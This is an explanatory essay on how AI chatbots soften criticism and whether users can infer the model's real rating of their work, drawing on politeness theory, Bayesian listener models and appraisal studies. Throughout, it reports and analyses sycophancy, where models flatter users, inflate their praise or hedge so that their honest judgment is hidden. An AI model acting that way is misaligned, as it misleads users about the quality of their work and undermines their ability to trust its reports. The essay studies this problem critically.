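# Softened AI Feedback and Whether Readers Can Tell What the Model Thinks

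## Softened feedback and the judgment behind it

Softened feedback is criticism worded in a way that reduces its force. Teachers, managers and friends give it, and so do the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude when a user asks for an opinion on an essay, a business plan or a poem. The wording spares the user's feelings, but it can also leave the user unsure or mistaken about how good the model thinks the work is.

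Suppose a user asks a chatbot for its opinion of a weak short story, in which the two characters talk alike and the ending has no connection with anything before it. The model calls the premise wonderfully atmospheric, then says that the dialogue could perhaps be a little more distinct and that the author might consider whether the ending feels fully earned. It finishes by praising the author's eye for place and says it hopes to read more. A user guessing the model's rating from this reply might reasonably say six out of ten, perhaps seven, even if the model's own rating was three.

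That 3 is the model's judgment, meaning its evaluation of the work as distinct from the words that convey it. A verdict is the sentence or rating in a response that states the overall judgment, such as "this draft is not ready to send out". The reply about the story has no verdict. Softening is any wording that reduces the force of the criticism. "Perhaps", "a little" and "might consider" are hedges, which Wilamová (2005) describes in *On the Function of Hedging Devices in Negatively Polite Discourse* as markers that weaken an utterance. The reply is also a compliment sandwich, with praise before and after the criticism.

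The reply also obscures how serious each fault is for the work as a whole. An afternoon of line editing would fix the dialogue, but the ending ruins the story. The reply describes both faults in the same mild terms, so the user could list them correctly and still not know that the ending matters far more.

### Why people soften criticism

The most influential account is Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987), which proposes a single model to explain parallels in polite speech across Tamil, English and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. The model centres on face, the public self-image that people claim for themselves and try not to damage in one another. Someone who shares a story is claiming to be able to write one, and criticism contradicts that claim. The critic also has face to protect. *Face Management and Negative Strengthening* (Gotzner and Mazzarella, 2021) points out that a speaker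 may prefer "not kind" to "mean" partly to seem benevolent and guarded.

Brown and Levinson treated the weight of a threat to face as a sum:

W = P + D + R

P is the power the hearer has over the speaker, D is the social distance between them, and R is how much of an imposition the act is in their culture. The greater the weight, the more likely the speaker is to soften. Gotzner and Mazzarella illustrate this with the remark "Your publication list is not rich". It weighs more when a student intern says it to a head of department than the other way round, and more between researchers who have just met than between office mates.

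Positive politeness softens the threat by affirming the hearer, with compliments or signs of interest. Negative politeness avoids imposing on the hearer, with hedges and indirect phrasing. The reply about the short story uses both, with compliments at the start and end and hedges in the middle. A speaker can be even more indirect by making an off-record remark, which leaves the hearer to decide what it means. *The Risk of Polite Misunderstandings* (Bonnefon, Feeney and De Neys, 2011) gives three versions of one criticism. "Your report needs more work" is direct, "Your report might need a little more work" is hedged, and "Good reports need work" is off-record because it isn't explicitly about the hearer's report.

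Bonnefon and colleagues argue that people convey more sensitive information with more elaborate politeness, eventually at the expense of clarity. If the worst work gets the most softening, feedback on a bad draft starts to sound like feedback on a middling one.

People soften criticism about as readily as the theory predicts, though the formula fits less well. Bersier, Mazzarella and Zufferey (2026) analysed what 40 French speakers wrote when asked what they would say in a series of workplace conflicts. Of 569 direct criticisms, 473 (83%) came with some softening act, such as thanks, a compliment or a request to put the matter right. Participants were more direct when they imagined themselves as the superior, as P predicts, but they were also more direct with distant colleagues than with close ones, the reverse of what D predicts. These were written answers about imagined conflicts, and people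 may be more direct in writing than in person. Still, softening appears even in documents meant to evaluate people. In *Hedging to save face*, Ginsburg, van der Vleuten and colleagues used Brown and Levinson's theory to explain vague language in written assessments of doctors in training.

A language model has no obvious standing with the user to protect, so the human motive for softening feedback does not directly apply. Models can still use the same softened wording, because they learn from text that people wrote while trying to spare one another embarrassment, and developers then train them further towards outputs that human raters prefer.

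### An inflated judgment and a hidden judgment

If a user comes away believing the story is a 6 when a fair rating would be 3, there are two possible reasons. The model may have judged the story too generously, rating it a 6 and conveying that accurately, or it may have rated the story a 3 but worded its feedback in a way that led the user to believe it was a 6. The user sees much the same reply in both cases.

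A little arithmetic separates them. Let merit be the rating that a fair and competent reader would give the work. Then

guess − merit = (guess − judgment) + (judgment − merit)

Recovery means correctly inferring the model's judgment from its words, so (guess − judgment) is the recovery error, and (judgment − merit) is the inflation. The user's three points of error are all inflation when the judgment is inflated, and all recovery error when the judgment is accurate but hidden. Both kinds can also occur together. If a model rates the story 5 and words its reply so that the user guesses 7, the user's error is four points, two of each kind.

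The distinction matters because plainer wording fixes feedback that hides the model's judgment, but if the judgment itself is inflated, plainer wording only states the wrong rating more clearly.

Inflated feedback is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the facts warrant. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses a case in which ChatGPT called a writer's work "clear" and "intimate" amid other, seemingly over-the-top flattery. The paper also cites evidence that many chatbots give more positive feedback on items in which the user has a stake. Warmer feedback might reflect a judgment that has shifted in the user's favour or the same judgment expressed more kindly, and readers can't tell which from the tone alone.

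Measures of excessive praise have this difficulty too. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, score the praise in a response, estimate how much praise is warranted, and count only the excess. Their estimate rises with the quality of the user's contribution relative to the ability expected of that user, so warm praise for simple arithmetic is warranted for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of responses on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry. The contrast is worrying for anyone who shares a story, because fiction, like moral reasoning, has no answer key. But the method compares the praise with the merit of the contribution and doesn't measure the model's own judgment. A high score could equally mean that the model overrated the work or that it rated the work correctly and then padded the reply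 with praise.

An experimenter needs some evidence of the judgment from outside the reply to tell these apart. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) offers a workable rule for factual questions. It counts a model as sycophantically agreeing with a false claim only if the model has been shown to give the right answer when the prompt is neutral. A short story has no right answer to check against, so it is harder to say what counts as a model's own judgment of one.

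Another approach judges the conclusion and tolerates warmth. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, has the scorer find the sentence that most favours the user and decide whether the takeaway would change without it. The fault is small if removing a mild compliment leaves the core stance intact, and the score is worse if the removal changes the takeaway. An independent assessment accompanied by mild praise of the user's process earns the best mark. This is a sensible way to avoid punishing kindness, but it is aimed at conclusions bent towards the user, so it might pass a reply that hedges so much that nobody could find its honest conclusion.

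*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) studies that last kind of failure in conversations where users state something false while asking for study resources or academic papers. It distinguishes explicit refutation from indirect pushback, in which a model disagrees through hedges or qualifications without saying that the user is wrong. A simple yes-or-no label for sycophancy can count such a response as not sycophantic even though the user keeps the false belief. In the paper's experiment, 300 crowdworkers rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's response, and indirect pushback often failed to correct their beliefs. The experiment measured beliefs about facts and did not ask participants to guess what a model thought of their own work, so it leaves open how far the finding applies to a model's rating of that work.

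Researchers differ on where to draw the line between hedging and sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire project, began with a deliberately broad preliminary list of nine facets of sycophancy, which included hedging alongside agreement and uncritical evaluation. This grouping makes sense from the user's side, since flattery and hedging can both make a weak story look better than it is. It is less useful to someone trying to fix the feedback, who needs to know whether to change the rating or the wording.

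### Measuring recovery

A test of recovery compares the feedback writer's own rating with the rating a reader infers from the feedback. Recovery error is the inferred rating minus the writer's own, so it is positive when the reader thinks the judgment is more favorable than it is. Suppose the model's own rating of the short story is 3, and four people who read its reply guess 6, 5, 7 and 6. Their errors are +3, +2, +4 and +3, and the mean recovery error is +3.

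Now the user rewrites the ending. The model judges the new draft to be a 7 and replies in much the same tone, and readers guess 7 on average. The mean error for this draft is zero, but readers' guesses rise by only one point from the first draft to the second, while the model's judgment rises by four.

Average error and the ability to tell good work from bad can come apart completely, as two further groups of imaginary readers show.

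| Readers | Average guess for the weak draft (model holds 3) | Average guess for the better draft (model holds 7) | Mean recovery error over both drafts | Gap the readers see (model holds 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the example | 6 | 7 | +1.5 | 1 |
| Those who guess three points too high every time | 6 | 10 | +3 | 4 |
| Those who guess 5 whatever the reply | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Readers who always guess three points too high have the largest average error in the table, but they see the full difference between the drafts, and a regular user of the chatbot might learn to subtract three. Readers who guess 5 every time have an average error of zero, but they have learned nothing from the feedback, and subtracting a fixed number would not help them tell the drafts apart.

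The two measures also matter for different decisions. Someone deciding whether to send a story to a magazine needs the level to be right, and a constant error of three points could lead to the wrong decision. Someone choosing between two drafts, or checking whether a revision helped, needs the gap between the versions to be right. A constant error is also hard to maintain on a scale that stops at 10, because readers can't guess 12 for a draft the model thinks is a 9. Readers who guess far too high for weak work will therefore tend to miss differences near the top of the scale.

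Averages also hide disagreement among readers, and an actual user is only one reader. Suppose the four guesses for the better draft are 7, 6, 8 and 7. If each is paired with each guess for the weak draft, the better draft scores higher in 11 of the 16 pairs, ties in four and scores lower in one. If the guesses were just as spread out but the averages were four points apart, the better draft would score higher in all 16.

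Recovery error can also be negative. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of how people express uncertainty, says that doctors may call a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Patients often recognise the understatement, and those who take it literally come away too hopeful. But a doctor may also say "possibly" and mean exactly that. *Facework and uncertain reasoning in health communication* warns that when the news is bad, patients can mistake any such hedge for an attempt to soften it, and draw conclusions the doctor does not share. A user who has learned to distrust a chatbot's politeness could make the same mistake and infer a score of 3 from a reply that meant 6.

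Recovering the rating behind feedback is different from liking the feedback. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025), evaluators preferred model-written responses to human ones in 66% of trials, but this preference is not evidence that they could have named the rating behind the words. Recovering the rating is also different from improving the draft. A writer can repair an ending on request without learning that the draft was a 3, and may not know how to repair it even after learning the rating.

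## How a reader can work back from polite words to an opinion

Readers can interpret a polite reply using both its words and what they know about how people choose words. The Rational Speech Act framework, a family of mathematical models of conversation, shows how much they can infer this way. In this framework, a listener interprets a remark by considering what the speaker would have said in each possible situation, and the speaker chooses a remark by predicting how the listener will interpret it.

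*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains the reasoning with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker who has to pick one out with a single word says "blue". The word fits both the blue square and the blue circle, but a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else. The listener therefore gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4.

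A user who reads that the dialogue "could perhaps be a little more distinct" can consider how the feedback would have been worded if the dialogue were fine, or hopeless. Politeness makes this harder, because a plainer phrase may have been avoided out of kindness. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) includes both kindness and the speaker's wish to look good in its equations.

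### From literal meanings to a polite speaker

In the running example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how it was. Ann privately thinks it deserves s hearts, from 0 to 3. Her reply, w, is one of eight remarks: "It was" or "It wasn't", followed by "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing".

The calculation starts with an imaginary literal listener, L0, who takes words at face value:

P_L0(s | w) ∝ ⟦w⟧(s) · P(s)

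P_L0(s | w) is the probability this listener assigns to rating s after hearing w. ⟦w⟧(s) is how well the literal meaning of w fits that rating, from 0 to 1, and P(s) is the probability the listener assigned to that rating before Ann spoke. Yoon and colleagues made all four ratings equally likely at the start, and based the literal meanings partly on 51 people's answers in a separate experiment. ∝ means "proportional to", so the listener calculates the right-hand side for every rating, then scales the results to add up to 1.

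A speaker, S1, imagines talking to L0 and weighs being informative against being kind:

U(w; s; φ) = φ · ln P_L0(s | w) + (1 − φ) · E[V(s)] − C(w)

U is the usefulness of the remark to the speaker. ln P_L0(s | w) measures how informative the remark is. It is zero if the words would make L0 certain of Ann's real rating, and it falls steeply as they become misleading. V(s) is the value Bob places on a rating, which is the number of hearts, and E[V(s)] is the average of that value over what L0 would believe after hearing w. This average measures kindness and doesn't depend on what Ann thinks, so "amazing" is the kindest remark about any poem. The weight φ runs from 0, for a speaker who cares only about kindness, to 1, for one who cares only about informing. C(w) is a penalty that rises with the remark's length, so it is larger for "wasn't terrible" than for "terrible".

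S1 then picks a remark with probability

P_S1(w | s, φ) ∝ exp(α · U(w; s; φ))

where α is how reliably she chooses the most useful one. At zero she would choose at random.

A more realistic listener, L1, knows that speakers can be kind but not how much this one cares about kindness. He infers her opinion and her weighting together:

P_L1(s, φ | w) ∝ P_S1(w | s, φ) · P(s) · P(φ)

P(φ) is what he believed about the weighting beforehand. Yoon and colleagues again treated every value as equally likely.

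Some invented numbers show what L1 gains and loses. Suppose the poem deserves either 0 or 3 hearts, Ann can say only "terrible" or "amazing", and either word would leave a literal listener 95% sure of the matching rating. With α set to 1 and equal costs, the equations give these probabilities that Ann says "amazing":

| Ann's real rating | Ann mostly wants to inform (φ = 0.9) | Ann mostly wants to be kind (φ = 0.2) |
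|---|---|---|
| 0 hearts | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| 3 hearts | 0.95 | 0.94 |

If Bob starts out thinking all four combinations equally likely, "amazing" still leaves a 33% chance that Ann gives the poem 0 hearts, while "terrible" would raise that chance to 91%. Praise is harder to interpret because a kind speaker would offer it whether or not she liked the poem, but wouldn't insult the poem out of kindness. If Bob knew that Ann mostly wanted to inform him, the chance of 0 hearts after "amazing" would drop to 8%, and if he knew that she mostly wanted to be kind, it would rise to 47%.

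Ann may see all this coming. The final speaker, S2, plans her remark for L1 and cares what he concludes about her as well as about the poem:

U_total(w; s; ω; φ) = ω_inf · ln P_L1(s | w) + ω_soc · E[V(s)] + ω_pres · ln P_L1(φ | w) − C(w)

P_S2(w | s, ω) ∝ exp(α · U_total(w; s; ω; φ))

Ann's three weights, together written ω, are for informing Bob (ω_inf), being kind to him (ω_soc) and presenting herself well (ω_pres). E[V(s)] is now an average over L1's beliefs. φ is the mix of honesty and kindness that Ann wants Bob to see in her, and ln P_L1(φ | w) is higher when her remark w is stronger evidence of that mix.

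A speaker will call a bad poem terrible if she wants only to look honest, and will gush if she wants only to look kind. If she wants to look both honest and kind, she has an awkward choice, because no remark about a bad poem is both fully truthful and fully pleasant. "It wasn't terrible" is not fully truthful or fully pleasant, but it suggests that she cares about both honesty and kindness.

### What people say about a bad poem

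To test this, Yoon and colleagues gave 202 online participants in the United States 12 short scenarios each, one for every combination of four ratings and three goals. The speaker's goal was to give accurate feedback, make the listener feel good, or do both. Participants chose which of the eight remarks the speaker would most likely make. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance.

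When the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind and the work deserved 0 hearts, participants strongly favoured "wasn't terrible" and "wasn't bad". As ratings fell, their use of negation rose more steeply than when the speaker had only one goal. The estimated difference in slope was −1.33 compared with the informative goal (95% credible interval −1.69 to −0.98) and −0.50 compared with the kind goal (−0.92 to −0.07).

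The equations with all three aims (information, kindness and self-presentation) accounted for 97% of the variation in participants' choices. Without kindness they accounted for 96%, without self-presentation 92%, and with information alone 83%. These figures look close partly because participants almost never chose certain remarks for certain ratings, which most versions predict easily. A stricter comparison, which penalises flexibility, favoured the full version over the runner-up by a factor of at least 50,000. Only the full version reproduced participants' preference for "wasn't terrible".

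When the speaker had both goals, the fitted weights were 0.36 for information, 0.11 for kindness and 0.54 for self-presentation. On this account, Ann says "wasn't terrible" more to seem honest and considerate than to cheer Bob up. Self-presentation had the largest weight even when her only stated goal was accurate feedback.

*Talking with tact*, an earlier paper by the same group (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2016), tested how listeners infer a speaker's rating from a remark, which this experiment did not do. Thirty-five participants read that someone had called a cake or a talk "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" or "amazing", learned whether the speaker wanted to be honest, nice or mean, and guessed the speaker's real rating out of five hearts. When the speaker wanted to be honest, their guesses matched the words closely. When the speaker wanted to be nice, participants guessed appreciably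 lower ratings than the positive words suggested, but took "bad" at face value.

So people do discount praise when they know the speaker is trying to be kind. But these participants were told the speaker's goal. Another 45 were told the real rating and inferred the speaker's goals from that and the words. A chatbot user reading a softened reply is told neither, and these experiments didn't test whether people can infer both at once, as L1 does.

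A small result from Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2017), *I won't lie, it wasn't amazing*, suggests that some information does get lost. Listeners in a pilot experiment took both "it wasn't terrible" and "it wasn't amazing" to mean about two hearts out of five, although the first phrase literally rules out the bottom of the scale and the second rules out the top. They evidently went beyond the literal meanings but couldn't tell the two remarks apart. If a speaker said "it wasn't terrible" of work she gave one heart, a typical listener would overestimate her rating by one heart.

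### Three phrases from a chatbot

Recovering an opinion doesn't require a theory of the speaker's motives. It is enough to know how often the speaker uses a phrase for work of each quality, because Bayes' rule then gives the chance of each quality once the phrase appears:

P(quality | phrase) = P(phrase | quality) · P(quality) / P(phrase)

In this example, a chatbot judges drafts to be poor, fair or good, and the user considers each judgment equally likely before reading its reply. "Quality" here means the model's judgment, because a reader can use the rule to infer only what the words depend on. The frequencies in this table are invented for illustration.

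| Phrase | How often the model uses it for poor, fair and good drafts | Chance that the model judges the draft poor, fair or good |
|---|---|---|
| Opening praise | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| "Could be strengthened" | 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.47, 0.35, 0.18 |
| "Not ready to submit" | 0.7, 0.1, 0 | 0.875, 0.125, 0 |

Because the three judgments start out equally likely, the reader can find the probability of each one by dividing the phrase's frequency under that judgment by the sum of its frequencies under all three. For "could be strengthened", the probability that the model thinks the draft is poor is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.47.

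A reader can learn nothing about a draft's quality from the opening praise, however warm, because the model uses it equally often for every draft. A reader who knows this will draw the same conclusion from "could be strengthened" with or without the compliment. That phrase is weak evidence that the draft is poor, and the odds are still slightly better than even that it is fair or good. If the model calls a draft "not ready to submit", the reader can be almost certain that it is poor, because the model seldom uses those words for better work.

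The absence of a criticism can also be evidence. If the reply doesn't contain "not ready to submit", the chance that the draft is poor falls from 0.33 to 0.14, since the model would have used the phrase for 70% of poor drafts. But if a model never tells anyone that a draft isn't ready, the absence of the phrase shouldn't reassure the user.

The reader's starting beliefs also matter. In the poem experiment, Bob had no idea how good his poem was, but most authors have some opinion of their work. Suppose an author begins with chances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 that the model will judge the draft poor, fair or good. After reading "could be strengthened", this author puts the chances at 0.18, 0.41 and 0.41. The author's beliefs have shifted in the right direction, but the author still thinks the model probably didn't judge the draft poor. Scontras and colleagues make the same point about the blue shapes,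 where a strong enough expectation that the speaker will mention the circle can outweigh the inference towards the square.

### When the reader has the wrong picture of the speaker

Now suppose the reader assumes that the model uses "could be strengthened" for about 20% of poor drafts, 80% of fair ones and 40% of good ones. A person might well assume this after working with an editor who was blunt about poor work and saved the phrase for decent drafts. The same calculation then gives probabilities of 0.14 for poor, 0.57 for fair and 0.29 for good. The reader reasons correctly from a wrong assumption about the model and concludes that the draft is probably fair, although the model's actual habits make poor the most likely judgment.

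A reader can work out the opinion behind softened feedback if the wording varies with the quality of the draft and the reader knows the model's habits. If a model said "could be strengthened" about 80% of good drafts and 80% of bad ones, even a reader who knew its habits perfectly could learn nothing about a draft from the phrase. If the wording varies with quality, a reader who is wrong about the model's habits can still learn them.

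Under good conditions, people quickly learn how a speaker uses words like "might" and "probably". In *I know what you're probably going to say*, Schuster and Degen had participants watch 25 short scenes in which a speaker told a child the chances of getting a gumball of a certain colour from a machine. A cautious speaker said "might" when 60% of the gumballs were that colour and "probably" at 90%. A confident speaker said "might" at 25% and "probably" at 60%. Afterwards, participants heard the speaker again and guessed which machine the speaker was looking at. They took both words to mean higher chances when the cautious speaker said them.

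These participants had seen the gumballs beside the words every time. A chatbot user usually sees only the words, not what the model thought of the draft. After 25 softened replies, the user might know the model's common phrases well and still not know which ones it uses only for bad work. Asking for a rating each time would help only if the rating reflected the model's judgment.

A chatbot's habits are also less stable than one person's. A June update changed the conversational style of ChatGPT's default model (Mirchandani, *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to*, 2026). ChatGPT also has five settings for how it talks, though Komando says most people have never opened them (*These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, 2026). Neither article measures how the wording of criticism changed, but a change in general warmth could easily alter how often each phrase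 goes with poor work.

The prompt also affects how much weight a model gives to being informative and being kind. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* that instructions to be informative or kind shift these weights more sharply in models than in people. Zhao and Hawkins found that the default balance differs from model to model. A user may not know what instructions a company has given the chatbot on its website, and a friend's advice on how to read the chatbot may not apply if the friend uses different settings.

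People can keep separate expectations for different speakers, according to *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions*. To do that with a chatbot, users would have to notice when an update had changed the model, but the product may look exactly the same. If they missed the change, they would misread the new version by relying on what they had learned about the old one.

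### Readers with different conventions

A reader who uses words differently can misread even a consistent speaker. In *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025) studied how British and American readers interpret "slightly", "kind of", "quite", "very" and "extremely". In their first experiment, 23 people from the UK and 26 from the US read remarks such as "You've been very helpful" and rated how helpful, boring or impressive the speaker found the person or thing described.

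British readers took "quite" to be weaker than Americans did and "very" to be stronger, each by about 0.28 standard deviations. The other three words showed no reliable difference. The gap for "quite" appeared only with negative descriptions, such as criticism, so an American who reads that a plot is "quite boring" will tend to take the fault more seriously than a British reader will.

The other experiments count against the explanation that British readers expect more politeness and adjust for it. When a narrator reported the speaker's view, so that there was nobody to be polite to, the difference between the countries disappeared for "very" but remained for "quite". A further group rated how polite each remark was, and differences between the countries in those ratings did not significantly help explain the differences in interpretation.

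Machino and colleagues then fitted a version of the polite-speech equations to the answers. Letting only the literal meaning of "quite" differ between the countries captured much of the improvement in fit. The best-fitting version also let the penalty for adding a word and the weight on being informative differ. The kindness term added almost nothing, since removing it raised the prediction error by at most two points out of more than 11,000. Letting every parameter differ between the countries lowered the error by 56 points.

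This is hard to reconcile with the poem experiment, in which the social terms were essential. However, one study was about what people say and the other about what they understand, and Machino and colleagues suggest that their politeness ratings may have been a poor measure of kindness. They also treated each country as if everyone in it shared the same norms. Each interpretation experiment had around 20 participants per country, so the size of the gap is uncertain too. But if the difference in "quite" is mainly one of meaning, readers can't correct for it by allowing for politeness. They would have to know which variety of English the writer was using, and a chatbot's reply may give little sign of that.

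### What the theory cannot show

The equations describe what a well-informed and tireless reader could infer, but they don't show that actual readers do this. The listener L1 recovers opinions because Yoon and colleagues defined it to do so, and the close fit in their 2020 experiment is to speakers' choices. They also estimated the weights from those choices, so the theory alone doesn't predict how much a new writer will soften feedback.

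The chain of reasoning also ends one step too early to recover S2's opinion. S2 chooses her words based on what L1 will conclude, but the chain includes no L2 who knows this and tries to work out what she thinks. Yoon and colleagues left L2 out because they thought such reasoning was unlikely outside very special relationships. If they are right, a speaker who manages her image well has an advantage over an ordinary listener.

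*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) argues that the literal listener, the framework's starting point, has no clear place in the older account of conversation that the framework is meant to formalise, and that a speaker who plans for such a listener is naive. This criticism applies more to S1 than to S2, who plans for a listener who infers unstated meaning. It is a good reason not to treat the four steps as a description of how people think, though the equations could still predict their choices.

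Polite wording is sometimes a habit rather than a strategy. In an experiment with an artificial language, *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* found that people favoured the form that served their goal but drifted towards the usage they had recently seen. Language models given the same task relied almost entirely on their instructions. A reader can still apply Bayes' rule to habitual phrases, because it requires only how often each phrase accompanies each opinion. But a reader who has to guess those frequencies from motives will go wrong when the phrase was a habit, and may make a different mistake by assuming that a chatbot chooses words as a person does.

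Choosing among eight short remarks is also much simpler than writing a page of feedback. The poem equations cover one rating and one remark, so they don't show how much weight to give each of several criticisms. They also assume that the speaker has a settled opinion. If a language model has no stable judgment of a draft, even a perfect reader can't recover one from its feedback.

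## Experiments that compare what was meant with what was understood

Performance reviews are a good setting for testing whether people can infer an opinion from softened words, because the manager has a rating in mind, the employee hears only what the manager says, and researchers can question both afterwards. In *The illusion of transparency in performance appraisals*, Schaerer, Kern and colleagues (2018) reported six studies with 1,883 people, using real appraisals at one organisation and role plays with MBA students, undergraduates and online participants. Employees took their feedback as more positive than their managers expected them to, and the gap was wider when the feedback was negative.

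### Managers who think they were clear

Schaerer and Swaab (2019), in *Are you sugarcoating your feedback without realizing it?*, describe a survey of 173 managers and 566 employees at a multinational nonprofit about real appraisals. Employees rated how well they thought they had done in a recent appraisal, and managers predicted those ratings. The employees' ratings were higher than the managers' predictions, especially when the feedback was negative.

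Schaerer and Swaab think many managers soften bad news without realising it, whereas the usual explanation is that they do it on purpose, to avoid a quarrel or protect the employee's feelings. They blame the illusion of transparency, a speaker's tendency to overestimate how clearly their thoughts come across. The name comes from experiments by Gilovich, Medvec and Savitsky, which Berger (1999) recounts in *The Illusion of Transparency in Transmittal*. Participants overestimated how easily others could detect their lies and how plainly their disgust showed when they drank something foul.

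INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's online magazine, gives an example of how this could happen in a review. A manager is frustrated with an employee who keeps missing deadlines. She tells him she is pleased with his progress but would like him to work on his time management. She believes she has told him that his lateness is harming the whole department and that "meeting deadlines is not optional". He concludes that he is doing well enough apart from a few minor issues.

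The survey compared the employee's view with the manager's prediction of it, which is not the same as recovery error. The two are related as follows:

guess − judgment = (guess − expected guess) + (expected guess − judgment)

The guess is the rating the employee infers, and the expected guess is the rating the manager thinks the employee will infer. Suppose a manager privately rates an employee 3 out of 10 and expects him to guess 4, but he guesses 6. His recovery error is three points. The manager expected one of those points because she deliberately softened her words, and the other two come from the illusion of transparency.

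The survey could detect only the misunderstandings that managers were unaware of. If a manager rated an employee 3 but wanted him to believe he was a 6, and succeeded, the survey would show no gap, although he would be three points wrong about her opinion. A gap can also appear when nobody has been misled. If the manager feared that her 3 would sound like a 2, and the employee correctly took it as a 3, the gap would be one point. The survey therefore shows that managers misjudge how their criticism comes across, which is a good reason to expect recovery errors, but it doesn't measure the size of those errors.

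The role plays come closer, because the experimenters decided what the managers knew. In one, 117 MBA students played managers, each paired with an "employee" from an online panel. Each manager received the employee's scores on various capabilities, then delivered a review.

Schaerer and colleagues found in their third study that the illusion did not arise from employee bias, that is, from employees hearing what they wanted to hear. If it had, plainer wording would do little good. An earlier presentation of the research, Schaerer, Swaab and colleagues (2015), *Transparency illusions in performance appraisals*, also ruled out the possibility that employees had misinterpreted the feedback. The 2018 studies linked the illusion to managers' more indirect communication, so the wording was at least part of the problem.

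A manager could also overestimate her clarity because she already knows what she means, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Berger proposed an experiment to separate this from the feeling that one's thoughts are leaking out, but reported no results. Twenty students would play managers, 20 would play employees, and 20 observers would read the manager's briefing and then watch a video of the meeting. If knowing the facts were the whole problem, the observers should overestimate the clarity of the review as much as the managers did. If the managers' feelings added to it, the observers' estimates should fall between those of managers and employees. The distinction matters for language models because a model could write as though the reader had the same information it has, even if it has no feelings to leak.

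Schaerer and colleagues also checked whether their published studies overstated the effect. They pooled results, including those from 11 studies they had left unpublished, with 1,887 participants, and found an effect of d = 0.43, or 0.43 standard deviations. If predictions and ratings both followed bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen employee's rating would be higher than a randomly chosen manager's prediction about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no illusion. This effect is large enough to matter across an organisation, but little can be inferred from it about any one review.

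### A warning, a request and a bonus

The researchers tried three ways of making managers clearer. In the role play with MBA students, they warned one group of managers beforehand that their evaluations would not be evident to employees, who would probably see them differently. The gap between managers' and employees' perceptions disappeared in that group. In another study, the employee asked the manager to give feedback "as accurately as possible", and managers no longer overestimated how well the employee had understood them. In the last study, participants playing managers communicated more accurately when a $10 bonus depended on the employee accurately estimating his or her own performance rating.

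The bonus is the most relevant to recovery, because it paid managers when employees understood their ratings correctly. A warning could close the gap without helping the employee. In the example above, a warned manager might predict that the employee would think 6 instead of 4, leaving him as wrong as before about her rating of 3. Schaerer and Swaab say that the warned managers gave much more accurate feedback, so the warning seems to have changed their feedback as well as their predictions. But to earn the bonus, a manager would have to make the employee understand that his rating was 3, and any softening that hid the rating would cost her money, even if she softened it unintentionally. INSEAD Knowledge describes the bonus as the most effective remedy for both deliberate and accidental inflation.

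All three remedies fit the researchers' explanation that managers don't make enough effort to be accurate. A warning or $10 would not have helped managers who lacked the skill to be clear. The 2015 presentation reports that having managers consider arguments at odds with their own view also worked. That makes people think about other perspectives, so it may work for a different reason than money does.

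Schaerer and Swaab point out that bonuses can be expensive and that withdrawing them later could backfire. They also warn that very harsh evaluations could affect employees' well-being and make them more likely to leave. They argue that inflated feedback prevents people from learning, but the experiments they describe tested what employees understood and did not follow them to see whether clearer reviews improved their work.

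A chatbot user could easily make the same request for accuracy. But the request seems to have worked on human managers by making them feel accountable to the employee, and it may not have the same effect on a model.

### A tone of voice that only the writer hears

*Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger and colleagues, 2005) reports five experiments on how well people convey emotion and tone by email, which lacks the gesture, emphasis and intonation that help a listener in conversation. Senders tended to overestimate how effectively they could communicate. Two of the experiments suggested that they were overconfident because people find it hard to set aside their own perspective. The writer "hears" the sentence in the intended tone and doesn't notice that the tone is missing from the page.

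Berger describes an earlier experiment by Boaz Keysar that shows the same difficulty in readers. Participants learned private information that made a character's remark in a story sound sarcastic. They still thought another character who lacked that information would hear sarcasm, although nothing available to that character suggested it.

Knowing the reader well may not help. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010), in *The closeness-communication bias*, propose that people overestimate how well they communicate with those close to them. A friend who says a story "has a lot going on" may feel sure the author will know what that means, while a stranger might explain the comment more carefully.

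The email experiments measured whether readers recognized the writer's tone, which is only part of understanding the writer's judgment. An author could correctly see that a comment is meant seriously and still not know whether the reviewer rates the draft a 3 or a 5. But the experiments make it likely that written criticism is misunderstood more often than its writers suspect, even when they are not trying to be kind.

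### When a hedge sounds like tact

In the performance reviews, people formed too favourable an impression. In research on hedges, readers made the opposite mistake and took honest uncertainty for a polite way of breaking bad news.

Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, studied the severity bias, in which listeners told that a medical condition is "possible" or "likely" judge it more probable if the condition is more serious. An earlier explanation was that worrying events draw people's attention to high probabilities. Bonnefon and Villejoubert proposed instead that listeners interpret the word as tact, and do so more readily when the news is worse.

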